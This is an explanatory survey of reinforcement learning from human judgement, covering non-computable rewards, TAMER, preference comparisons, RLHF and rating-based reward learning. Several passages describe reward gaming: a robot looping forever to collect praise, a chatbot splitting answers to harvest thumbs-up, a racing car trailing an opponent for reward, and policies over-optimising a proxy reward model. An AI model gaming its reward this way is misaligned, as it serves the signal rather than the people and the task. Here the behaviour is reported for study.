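# Non-Computable Rewards in Reinforcement Learning: User Satisfaction and Human Judgement as Training Signals

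## What makes a reward non-computable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. In a board game, a program can calculate the reward from the final position. For many other tasks, no such program is available, so a person has to judge, for example, whether a customer left a conversation satisfied or whether an essay is good. A reward is non-computable if it depends on a person's judgement and no available program calculates it from the situation and the system's behaviour. The person who judges is called the evaluator and may be a user, a hired rater or a trainer.

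*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of the real use of large language models is open-ended work, such as creative writing, advice and brainstorming, where there is no correct answer to check against.

### States, actions and returns

Sutton and Barto give the standard set-up in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each step the system receives a state, which is the situation as the system records it, and takes an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new state. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. The system chooses its actions using a policy, which gives each possible action a probability in each state. Training shifts those probabilities towards actions that lead to more reward.

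"More" has to cover the future as well as the present, since an action that pays well now can spoil what comes later. Training therefore aims at the return, which adds up all the rewards to come and counts the distant ones for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes at the next step, 0.9 one step later, and 0.81 the step after that. Discounting also keeps the sum finite. For example, an endless series of rewards of 1 adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

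The reward function R(s,a) gives a number for each state s and action a. Sutton and Barto define this number as the expected reward after taking action a in state s, which allows the same action in the same state to earn different rewards on different occasions. The formalism is stricter about the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

Someone also has to supply the reward. The textbook places the reward calculation outside the learning system, even when both run on the same machine, because the reward defines the task and the system must not be able to change it at will. It advises designers to reward the goal itself, not the steps that usually lead to it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to do that and lose the game.

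### Two customers, one reply

Go is a clear example of a game with a computable reward. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes the reward used for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program: 0 at every step until the game ends, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Programmers wrote that rule before training began, and it gives the same result for the same finished game no matter who runs it.

Suppose two customers each ask a support chatbot "Where is my parcel?" and get the same reply, that the parcel is late and should come on Thursday. One customer rates the reply 5 out of 5 and the other rates it 2.

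The recorded state is the same in both conversations and so is the action. A function returns one output for one input, so no function of the recorded state and action can return both 5 and 2. The best it can do is a compromise. If the function returns some number c, its total squared error is (5 − c)² + (2 − c)², which is smallest at c = 3.5, the average. That number is 1.5 points away from what either customer said. (The average is best only by the standard of squared error. By plain distance, every number from 2 to 5 does equally well, which is hardly more helpful.)

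The textbook defines R(s,a) as an average, so 3.5 is its correct value if the two sorts of customer are equally common. But averaging limits what the system can learn. Suppose a different reply, one that offers a refund at once, would get a 2 from the first customer and a 5 from the second. It also averages 3.5, so training on the averages gives no reason to prefer either reply. Yet a chatbot that could tell the two customers apart could get a 5 every time.

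Perhaps the unhappy customer needed the parcel for a birthday on Wednesday and didn't mention it. Anything like this that affects the judgement but is missing from the data is hidden context.

### Three meanings of the word

"Non-computable" can refer to at least three different troubles, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the others.

In the theory of computation, a quantity is non-computable if no algorithm can work it out, however fast the machine. Some reinforcement learning objectives are non-computable in this sense. *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives*, Yang's 2025 doctoral thesis at MIT, treats an objective as a function that assigns a value to an entire infinite sequence of states. Such an objective is computable if a program can approximate its value to any desired precision after reading a finite number of states from the start. The discounted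 return is computable because later rewards count for less and less. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 66 steps adds at most 0.01. "Eventually reach the goal" is non-computable because a robot that has wandered for any number of steps without reaching the goal may still reach it on the next one. The long-run average reward is also non-computable, because the first million steps, or any other finite number, have no effect on it.

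Yang handles such objectives by writing them as limits of computable ones. A program can check "reach the goal within n steps" for any particular n, and the original objective is the limit of this check as n grows without bound. An objective like "walk to the goal, retrace the path, and repeat this forever" needs two limits, one inside the other. Yang proves that every objective the thesis considers is a nested limit of a computable function, except for those that also depend on a non-computable constant supplied from outside.

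A system can also use the limits to learn, by training for n = 1, then n = 2, and so on. If it chooses from a fixed, finite set of policies, its learned policy becomes near-optimal for the true objective at some finite n, but nobody can know in advance which n. The guarantee is stronger for computable objectives, because an algorithm can find a near-optimal policy with high probability from a finite number of samples.

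There are no people anywhere in this theory. The difficulty comes from infinity.

Another problem is that people can often tell good from bad without being able to state the rule they use. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tackled tasks where a person can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers while the system trained on it. They asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than scores in some domains. This approach became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces it to domains where designing a reward function is hard. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in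 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define it as learning from human feedback instead of an engineered reward function.

Motwani and colleagues used language models to test a version of the familiar idea that judging can be easier than producing. A small model wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared them in pairs and picked its favourite. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then compared these favourites with stories the small model had written in a single attempt. The favourites won more than half the time even when chosen from only two stories, and won more often as the number of stories grew. Because GPT-5.2 judged quality, the result shows agreement between two models and is weaker evidence about human taste. Still, we would expect this result if recognising a good story is easier than writing one.

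Finally, a reward can be non-computable because the necessary facts are missing, even if the rule is simple. Any programmer could write a check for whether a refund reached the customer's account by Friday, given the bank's records, but neither a person nor a program could tell from the chat log alone.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives a way to measure how much is missing. Majumdar's reliability ceiling is the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input removes:

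R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y, in bits, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty knowing the input X removes. The measure concerns the outputs of language models, but it also applies to ratings. In the parcel example, the rating is 5 or 2 with equal chance, which is one bit of uncertainty. The message and the reply are always the same, so they remove none of it, and the ceiling is 0. If the record also included whatever fact distinguishes the two customers, the ceiling would rise to 1. A larger model or longer training cannot raise the ceiling, because the message and the reply don't contain that fact.

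Majumdar then divides the shortfall into a resolvable part and a subjective part. The resolvable part comes from missing context that someone could supply, such as an order history or a user's style preferences. Majumdar holds that no intervention can remove the subjective part, because the correct output depends on the reader or the cultural moment and has no fixed value. As evidence, Majumdar cites benchmarks on which the leading models' scores cluster well below the maximum for most writing tests, but only near the maximum for mathematics tests with exact checking. This fits the theory, though unreliable grading of the writing tests could produce the same pattern. The two parts also seem harder to separate than the definitions suggest, because much of what "depends on the reader" becomes an ordinary missing fact once the system knows who the reader is and can ask.

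### Where user satisfaction belongs

User satisfaction involves both an unwritten rule and missing facts. No company can write a program that takes a transcript and returns how satisfied the customer was, and the parcel example shows that even a perfect reader of transcripts would sometimes have too little information to judge. A company can address the missing facts by recording more, such as who is asking, what they bought and whether they have asked before. To address the unwritten rule, it needs examples of people's judgements, which it would usually use to train a reward model to predict those judgements. Heidelberg University's *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes between using human feedback to speed up learning and relying on it as the only available reward signal, as when adapting a translation system to its user.

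Nothing shows that satisfaction is non-computable in the strict sense, and there is a short argument that it is computable. A rating form has five possible answers, and the number of possible conversations under ten thousand words is enormous but finite. So for one customer on one day, with all the relevant facts fixed, the ratings form a finite table with one entry per conversation, and a program can always look up an entry in a finite table. The argument assumes that every conversation has a definite rating, and it doesn't help anyone find the table, but it means that computability theory doesn't rule out computing the ratings. A goal about customers can still be of the kind Yang describes, such as "this customer will never again be dissatisfied", because "never again" covers an unlimited future.

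### Coded rewards began as judgements too

Mathewson argues that all rewards come from people, and that a coded reward is a judgement somebody managed to write down. On this view, whether a reward is coded or judged does not determine whether it is objective.

Even in Go, the reward depends on a human choice. Players don't always agree on when a game is over or exactly how to score it, and rule sets differ in rare cases. AlphaGo's developers chose the Tromp–Taylor rules, which give a computable score for any game. In Cart Pole, a classic exercise in which the system moves a cart to keep a pole upright, somebody likewise decided that upright was good and that longer was better.

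The judgement is easier to see in more complicated settings. For the video game Dota, OpenAI's researchers rewarded a weighted mixture of signals from the game, and people who knew the game chose the weights. When the researchers rewarded only wins and losses, training was about ten times slower. Sony's researchers, who trained a system to race in Gran Turismo, first rewarded progress around the track, but the car would follow a fast opponent and earn reward without trying to win, so they added a reward for overtaking.

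A goal that is easy to state in words can still be hard to translate into a numerical reward. Yang gives the example of a robot that should cross a grid to a flag without stepping in water, on slippery ground that sends one move in ten astray. If the penalty for water is too small, the robot walks through it. If the penalty is too large, the robot stays where it is, since that is the surest way to avoid the water. Only a middle range of penalties produces the intended behaviour, and that range changes with the discount rate. The coded reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants.

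Go and customer satisfaction differ in whether anyone could write the judgement down beforehand. For some of the behaviour people want from machines, Mathewson expects that "we'll know it when we see it", and that interaction with humans will remain the one indispensable evaluation. The argument seems right about where rewards come from, but the difference still matters. Once the rule for scoring Go exists as code, it can score a billion games consistently with little computation and no further human judgement, whereas measuring customer satisfaction requires a customer each time. The Gran Turismo case also suggests that "beforehand" is a matter of degree, since the designers wrote a rule, watched the results, and wrote another.

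### Verifiable and non-verifiable rewards

Researchers who train language models now mostly call rewards or tasks "verifiable" or "non-verifiable". A verifiable reward is one that a program can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual domains: mathematics, computer code, formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games with a winner. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this sort of training, recommends such rewards wherever they are available, because a program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run and is unaffected by flattery. It concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) says the same of open-ended writing. For such tasks, developers use people's preferences or, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes, rubrics (written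 lists of criteria).

"Non-verifiable" and "non-computable" describe nearly the same rewards. "Non-verifiable" is newer and has the advantage of not suggesting a theorem, but it doesn't distinguish rewards whose rule nobody has written down from rewards that depend on a missing fact. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* lists factual questions as verifiable because a database supplies the answer, while Majumdar calls them only "ideally verifiable" because the answer is not in the question. Both classifications are reasonable, since whether a program can check something depends on what it has access to. The bank, for example, can routinely confirm the refund that nobody could confirm from the chat log.

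A single piece of work can also have both verifiable and non-verifiable qualities. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) points out that code can pass its tests and still be unreadable. Whether it runs is verifiable, but its clarity and style are not. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies checks that can catch an error but cannot confirm that an answer is right, because they test conditions that every correct answer meets but many wrong answers meet too. A few unit tests on a program are like this, as are most of the checks a company could run on its chatbot. Software can reject a reply that gives the wrong delivery date or breaks the refund policy, but a reply that passes both checks may still get a low rating.

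### How a judgement reaches the system

What the software can't check has to come from the evaluator. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, make the customary division between explicit feedback, which people give on purpose, and implicit feedback, which developers read off people's behaviour. The main explicit kinds are these:

- Rating: the evaluator picks a number on a scale, often in a survey after the conversation.
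- Thumbs up or down: the user presses a button beside a reply.
- Comparison: the evaluator picks the better of two replies.
- Correction: the evaluator states what the system got wrong or should have done.

Implicit feedback is more of a mixed bag. Clicks and viewing time come from older systems such as recommenders, and recent work on chatbots, including *UXBench* (2026) and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), has added signs that are peculiar to conversation:

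- Click or skip: the user opens what the system offered, or passes over it.
- Dwell time: the user stays on an item for a long or a short while.
- Skimming: the user's next message comes too soon for the user to have read the reply.
- Rephrasing: the user asks for the same thing again in other words.
- Request for clarification: the user asks for something the reply left out.
- Praise or complaint in passing: the user writes "great" or "that's wrong" and carries on.

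Papers differ on which feedback counts as explicit and which as implicit. Sharma and colleagues count corrections as explicit, whereas *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* treats a message that points out a mistake and says how to fix it as implicit. A user who sends such a message intentionally says the reply was wrong, but is probably trying to get a better answer rather than grade the system.

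People rarely volunteer feedback. Sharma and colleagues cite a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which only 38,992 contain any feedback, much of it as terse as "wrong". *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, for nine weeks. In about 36,000 conversation turns, they pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button roughly 200 times. The study also used software to score the sentiment of users' messages, which is possible for any message that follows a reply, and found that users were more likely to express negative sentiment than positive.

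## The view that judgement is a hidden function to be learned

Because there are so few judgements, a training method has to use each one to help score many replies that nobody judged. One approach is to assume that the judgements follow a pattern and train a model to find it. Software can learn to find cats in photographs from examples that people have labelled, although nobody can write a formula for what a cat looks like. This view treats satisfaction the same way and assumes that some function gives the evaluator's judgement for each state and action. Nobody can write the function down, but each judgement gives its value at one point, and a model can estimate the values in between.

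Learning judgement as a hidden function works only if a single number can represent what the evaluator wants and a model can learn that number from examples.

### Can one number represent a goal?

Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard reinforcement learning textbook, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004, as Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum, over time, of a single number that the system receives. The hypothesis is still disputed, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's dogmas.

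Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which it is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a record of what happened at every step. The preferences also cover gambles that might lead to one history or another. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent these preferences if, and only if, they meet five conditions:

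- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. "I can't say" is not allowed.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
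- Temporal indifference: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility. They guarantee a value u(h) for every whole history h. The last condition is new, and it allows that value to break up into rewards for single steps. If the step t comes first and h follows, then:

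u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the usual return, except that the discount can vary from step to step. Without temporal indifference, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the entire history, so calculating it could require a perfect memory. This may not matter much for a chatbot, because the state already contains the conversation so far.

Some sensible goals violate the conditions. Suppose a shop wants its chatbot to sell as much as possible while keeping average satisfaction to at least 3 out of 5. A polite script sells £10 per customer with a satisfaction of 3, and a pushy script sells £50 with a satisfaction of 2. The shop prefers the polite script because the pushy one falls below the limit. Now suppose half the customers instead get a free-advice script, which sells nothing and has a satisfaction of 4. Mixed with the polite script, it gives average sales of £5 and a satisfaction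 of 3.5. Mixed with the pushy script, it gives £25 and exactly 3. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the shop now prefers the one with the pushy script. This reversal violates independence, and no single reward can reproduce it. Bowling and colleagues give a similar abstract example and show that such limits can also violate continuity.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some other tasks have no suitable reward either. This can happen when a task requires consistency. Suppose a company accepts British or American spelling from its chatbot as long as emails and chats match. The company must set four rewards, one for each spelling in each medium. The two consistent policies must tie for the highest total. But the two inconsistent policies use the same four rewards in different pairs, so their combined total equals that of the consistent policies, and at least one of them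 must score as well as a consistent policy. Adding the earlier choice of spelling to the state solves this problem. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that checks whether a task has a suitable reward and constructs one if it does.

Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to cases where the goal belongs to a designer rather than to the system pursuing it. The designer may observe things the system doesn't, and the reward depends on the designer's observations. User satisfaction could therefore be a valid reward even if the system could never calculate it.

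Psychologists have found many ways people's choices violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it. That seems a fair defence of the theorem, but it is less useful to anyone who has to learn the reward, because their only evidence is behaviour. Answering a survey is also behaviour, perhaps done in a hurry, and any irrationality in the answer enters the data.

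### Learning from approval

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", proposed a simple method for finding a reward from a few key presses. A human trainer watches the system act and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The trainer doesn't need to program, demonstrate the task or explain what was wrong.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assume that the trainer's feedback follows a function H: S×A→R, which takes a state and an action and returns a number. The system keeps an estimate of this function, Ĥ, and repeats the following loop:

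1. Read any feedback h that the trainer has given since the last step.
2. If there is some, calculate the error h − Ĥ(s,a) for the state and action that the trainer was judging.
3. Adjust Ĥ to make the error smaller.
4. Observe the new state and calculate Ĥ for every available action.
5. Take the action with the highest value and wait for the next step.

Silence causes no update, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied and have gone home.

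One key press can affect many moves. Suppose Ĥ scores a Tetris move by adding the number of gaps it creates to the number of rows it adds to the stack's height, each multiplied by a weight that starts at 0. The system makes a move that creates two gaps and adds one row, and the trainer disapproves, so h = −1. The prediction was 0, so the error is −1. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on gaps becomes 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2 and the weight on height becomes −0.1. The system now chooses a move that only adds one row over a move that only creates one gap, although the trainer has never judged either.

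The system can always take the highest-scoring action, which would usually be a mistake in reinforcement learning because it might never try anything better. Here, the trainer's repeated disapproval lowers the score of a bad action until another one overtakes it, so the system still tries other actions. Ĥ doesn't have to match H exactly, because the system behaves as it would with the true function if Ĥ ranks the actions in each state correctly.

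Nine people trained Tetris systems this way, each doing two practice runs before the run that was measured. By the third game, their systems cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. One method that learned from the game's own score cleared 5 lines in its third game and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Some automatic methods did far better with much more practice. A genetic algorithm learned nothing in its first 500 games but reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the system further. The experiment doesn't show whether their judgement or the simple linear model limited the systems' performance.

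Tetris moves come slowly enough for a person to judge each one. Knox and Stone also used Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, with a new action about every 150 milliseconds. A trainer can't respond that fast, so the system spread the feedback from each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. On average, the systems taught by 19 trainers learned faster at first than an automatic method, but a well-tuned automatic method caught up after about five attempts.

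### Why the system doesn't add up its praise

Reinforcement learning normally maximises the return, but TAMER maximises only the next judgement, which amounts to setting the discount rate γ to 0. Knox and Stone's original reason was that the trainer's judgement already accounts for later consequences. Someone who disapproves of a gap in Tetris is thinking of the trouble it will cause later, so adding up future judgements would count that trouble more than once.

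Adding up praise can also go badly wrong. Suppose a robot is being trained to walk to a door, where the task ends, and it finds a loop of four steps, one of which leads towards the door. The trainer approves of that step and, out of kindness, says nothing about the other three. Each lap earns 1, and there is no limit on laps. Reaching the door would end the praise, so a robot that maximises the total never arrives. Discounting helps only if it is severe. At γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth about 25, while walking straight to a door five steps away earns less than 5. At γ = 0, the robot takes whichever step earns the most approval now.

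In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone called this positive reward cycle the "positive circuits" problem and linked it to people's generosity. Of 46 trainers in earlier experiments, 45 gave more praise than blame, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose systems couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more praise than blame.

To test the effect, Knox and Stone modelled the feedback of 19 trainers on Mountain Car and had a learning program maximise the feedback each model predicted, at various discount rates. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance on the task. Yet each of these runs collected more predicted praise, the program's only measure of success, than the corresponding run at γ = 0.

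Those trainers had originally taught a system that looked only at immediate approval, so their feedback may have suited that system. In a further experiment, 42 people trained a simulated robot in a maze with the discount rate already in place, which removed that advantage. Performance again fell as γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was clear, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 could have been due to chance. In 35 of the 42 resulting models, the robot could have earned praise forever by going round in a loop.

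Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, had found a related problem when they combined human approval with a coded reward. They described the coded reward as flawless but uninformative, and human feedback as informative but flawed. When they added predicted approval to the reward, the system improved during training, but its performance collapsed within 50 attempts after the trainer left. When they used predicted approval only to influence the choice of the next action, the improvement lasted. This evidence is modest because the only trainers were two of the authors, but it agrees with the maze experiment.

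A system can sometimes learn from human rewards while looking more than one step ahead. Knox and Stone (2014) found that the problem shrinks, and sometimes disappears, if the task continues after the system reaches the goal. Presumably this is because reaching the goal no longer cuts off future praise. Their revised method, VI-TAMER, learned successfully from the long-run sum of human rewards, and in doing so learned the task at a higher level.

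Ho (2015) studied whether teachers expect a learner to treat rewards and punishments as things to collect or avoid, or as feedback on its actions. A parent who gives a child a sticker may mean "that was right" rather than "here is something to collect". TAMER treats approval as a label on an action. A company that rewarded its chatbot for the total number of thumbs-up in a conversation would be treating approval as something to collect, and the chatbot might learn to give two half-answers where one full answer would have done.

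### Learning from comparisons

Approval on a numerical scale has another weakness, which is that different people use the scale differently. Comparisons avoid this, but a comparison doesn't come with a number, so the designer needs an assumption that connects choices to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. If A and B have equal rewards, people choose each half the time. If people choose A 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, so the gap in reward must be ln 3, or about 1.10. These gaps add up, so if people also choose B over C 75% of the time, the gap between A and C is about 2.20. The model then predicts that people will choose A over C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

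A training program fits a reward model by adjusting it to assign higher probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen option. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave both options 50%, 0.29 if it gave the chosen option 75%, and 1.39 if it gave the chosen option 25%.

The model's predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding 100 to every reward changes none of them, and comparisons can't show whether either reply was any good. The estimated size of a gap depends entirely on how often people choose each option. If everyone slightly prefers A, the estimated gap grows without limit. If half of customers badly want an explanation and the other half badly want a refund, the estimated gap is zero, just as it would be if nobody cared.

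Christiano and colleagues used this model in their 2017 experiments, which covered video games and simulated robots. People compared clips that were one to two seconds long, and the score for a clip was the sum of the rewards within it. They could also call two clips equal or decline to compare them. The fitting procedure assumed a 10% chance that a person answered at random, so it never predicted a choice with more than 95% confidence.

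For most of the tasks, the researchers hid a coded reward from the system and used it to check the results. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match a system trained on the coded reward. Seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. With human feedback the system never beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the coded reward with a comparable learning method, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. People judged less than 1% of the system's behaviour, and the experiments took between half an hour and five hours of their time.

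"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes teaching a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour with no coded reward, using 900 comparisons in under an hour. Because there was no score to check, the evidence is a video of the backflips.

Collecting new comparisons throughout training was important. When the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the beginning, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. A plausible explanation is that the early clips contained too little good play for the model to learn what winning looked like.

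### From robots to language models

Researchers began to apply the method to language models in 2019. Lambert treats the recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, as the standard early form of RLHF:

1. Train a language model on examples of good answers, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing the text.
2. Ask people to compare answers to the same prompt, and train a reward model on their choices.
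3. Have the language model write new answers, score them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.

InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. The developers averaged the penalties over each prompt's pairs so that prompts with many answers didn't dominate the training.

The last step also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the training program maximises:

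average of r(x,y) − β × average of ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting model, and both averages are over answers from π. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose the starting model gives a certain answer once in 1,000 attempts and the new one gives it once in 10. The ratio is 100 and its logarithm is about 4.6, so with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers that answer's reward by 0.46. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy, and training a system too far to raise its score can make its answers worse.

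In the usual set-up, the whole task is one prompt and one answer. A positive reward cycle can't arise because there is only one judgement to maximise. Like a TAMER trainer, the evaluator is supposed to take everything into account in that judgement. The danger of such cycles could return if developers trained a model on whole conversations and added up a separate score for every reply.

The three-step recipe is now mainly of historical interest as a complete way to train a chatbot. In the November 2026 edition of the book, Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes imitating good answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. RLHF has a narrower role in this process than it had in 2022. It is mainly used to teach style and other subtle preferences that are hard to quantify and for which nobody has a formula.

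Developers still use comparisons, and the standard reward model still has the Bradley–Terry form. However, direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, uses comparisons to adjust the language model itself, without training a separate reward model. It solves the same mathematical problem, so it still assumes a hidden reward. Many developers also use LLM judges to make comparisons that people would once have made, because human data is expensive. Lambert reports that these judges still tend to predict preferences less accurately in tests than models trained specifically as reward models.

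### Ratings or comparisons?

A customer in a support chat normally sees one reply, so a company is more likely to have ratings than comparisons. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) argue in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that ratings are also more informative. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit of information, while a rating on a four-level scale can provide two. Ratings can also express absolute quality. Someone who sees two terrible clips can rate both as terrible, but if asked to compare them, can only say that they are equally good.

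Their method, R4, uses the order of the ratings but not the distances between them. It takes one clip from each rating level, has the reward model rank the clips, and penalises the mean squared difference between rank and rating. For example, if three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. A clip rated 5 therefore has to rank above a clip rated 4, but its predicted reward doesn't have to be higher by any particular amount. This avoids a difficulty that Christiano and colleagues met when predicting exact scores for robot behaviour, where the size of the rewards varied a great deal and comparisons worked much better.

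Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 against three comparison-based methods and an older rating-based method on six simulated robot tasks. R4 learned significantly faster than all of them on three tasks and reached a higher final score on four. Every method received the same number of judgements, and since each comparison involves two clips, the comparison-based methods needed twice as much viewing. But all these judgements were simulated, and a program assigned each rating from the coded reward without mistakes or inconsistency. The main argument for comparisons is that people make them more consistently than ratings, which an experiment with perfectly consistent simulated raters can't test.

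The authors also recruited eight people to rate clips of simulated robots, with 100 ratings per person for each task. R4 beat the older rating-based method on both tasks, which supports it as a way to use human ratings. This part of the study didn't include comparisons, so it doesn't show whether people should give ratings or comparisons. Participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, which suggests that rating is easy but not that it is consistent.

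Lambert reports that developers training language models usually reduce ratings to a choice between a better and a worse answer. For Llama 2, Meta kept some of the information this loses by requiring a larger reward gap between answers with very different ratings, so a 5 and a 2 had to be further apart than a 5 and a 4. Meta dropped this requirement for Llama 3 because its benefit had shrunk as training was scaled up.

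### One stable function, observed with noise

Participants in the rating study chose their own scales, with 4 to 12 levels, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar coded rewards. Kharyal and colleagues take these differences as a sign that human ratings capture preferences that the coded reward misses, but inconsistent rating could produce the same pattern.

To learn from such data, a designer must decide what counts as preference and what counts as error. The methods in this section all treat the preference as a single function and any remaining variation as noise. Kharyal and colleagues' mathematical guarantees assume that each person has a fixed reward function and assigns ratings without error. Christiano and colleagues allow for error but still explain every choice by one underlying reward. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as a system improves,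 so they designed TAMER to keep updating its estimate of the function. They didn't test this suspicion.

If the assumption is right, more data will solve the problem. Suppose each rating is the true value plus a random error, typically of about one point. The average of 100 ratings will be off by about 0.1, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.01. The same calculation can be applied to the reply about a late parcel, which one kind of customer rated 5 and the other rated 2. With 10,000 ratings, the company would have a very precise estimate of 3.5, a rating that no customer gave.

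## The view that the function needs more inputs than state and action

One way to explain the two parcel customers' different judgements is that a function produces each judgement but needs more inputs than state and action. Instead of R(s,a), we can write R(s,a,z), where z stands for anything else that affects the judgement. If z records the Wednesday deadline, the function can return 2 for one customer and 5 for the other, and the difference that looked like noise is explained by an input that R(s,a) left out.

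Researchers have proposed several inputs that might belong in z, including the system's past behaviour and the evaluator's mood and identity. Some have tested their proposals on people, while others have used simulated evaluators or mathematics alone.

### What the system did before

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's feedback on an action depends on how the learner usually behaves. They recruited participants online to train a virtual dog, which had to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green squares. After every step, the participant gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50. Its labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, and the midpoint meant doing nothing.

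Each dog took three walks, which the researchers had programmed in advance. On the first two, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest safe route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour. All the participants therefore judged the same first step from the same square, but their feedback differed:

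| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Individual responses varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 20 points in each group. The "bad" group still differed clearly from the other two, though the difference between "alright" and "good" could be due to chance.

TAMER and similar methods store one number for each state and action. If the three groups were equally large, the best single number for this step would be about −6.4. That would discourage the step even in a bad dog, whose trainers wanted to encourage the step.

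MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people judge an action against the learner's current standard. Reinforcement learning already had a measure of this, the advantage function:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Q(s,a) is the expected return if the system takes action a in state s and follows its usual policy afterwards. V(s) is the expected return if it follows its usual policy from state s onwards. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the advantage as the gain from an action relative to the average action taken in that state.

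Suppose three actions have values of 0, 5 and 10. If the policy always picks the worst one, V is 0 and the middle action has an advantage of +5. If the policy always picks the best one, V is 10 and the middle action has an advantage of −5. So a trainer who follows the advantage function will praise the middle action in a poor learner and criticise it in a good one.

The advantage function also predicts that praise will fade as the policy improves. If the policy picks the worst and best actions equally often, V is 5 and the best action scores +5. If it picks the best action 90% of the time and the worst 10%, V is 9 and the best action scores +1. If it always picks the best action, that action scores 0. Earlier studies had found that trainers do give less feedback as training goes on, although the trainers may just have been getting tired.

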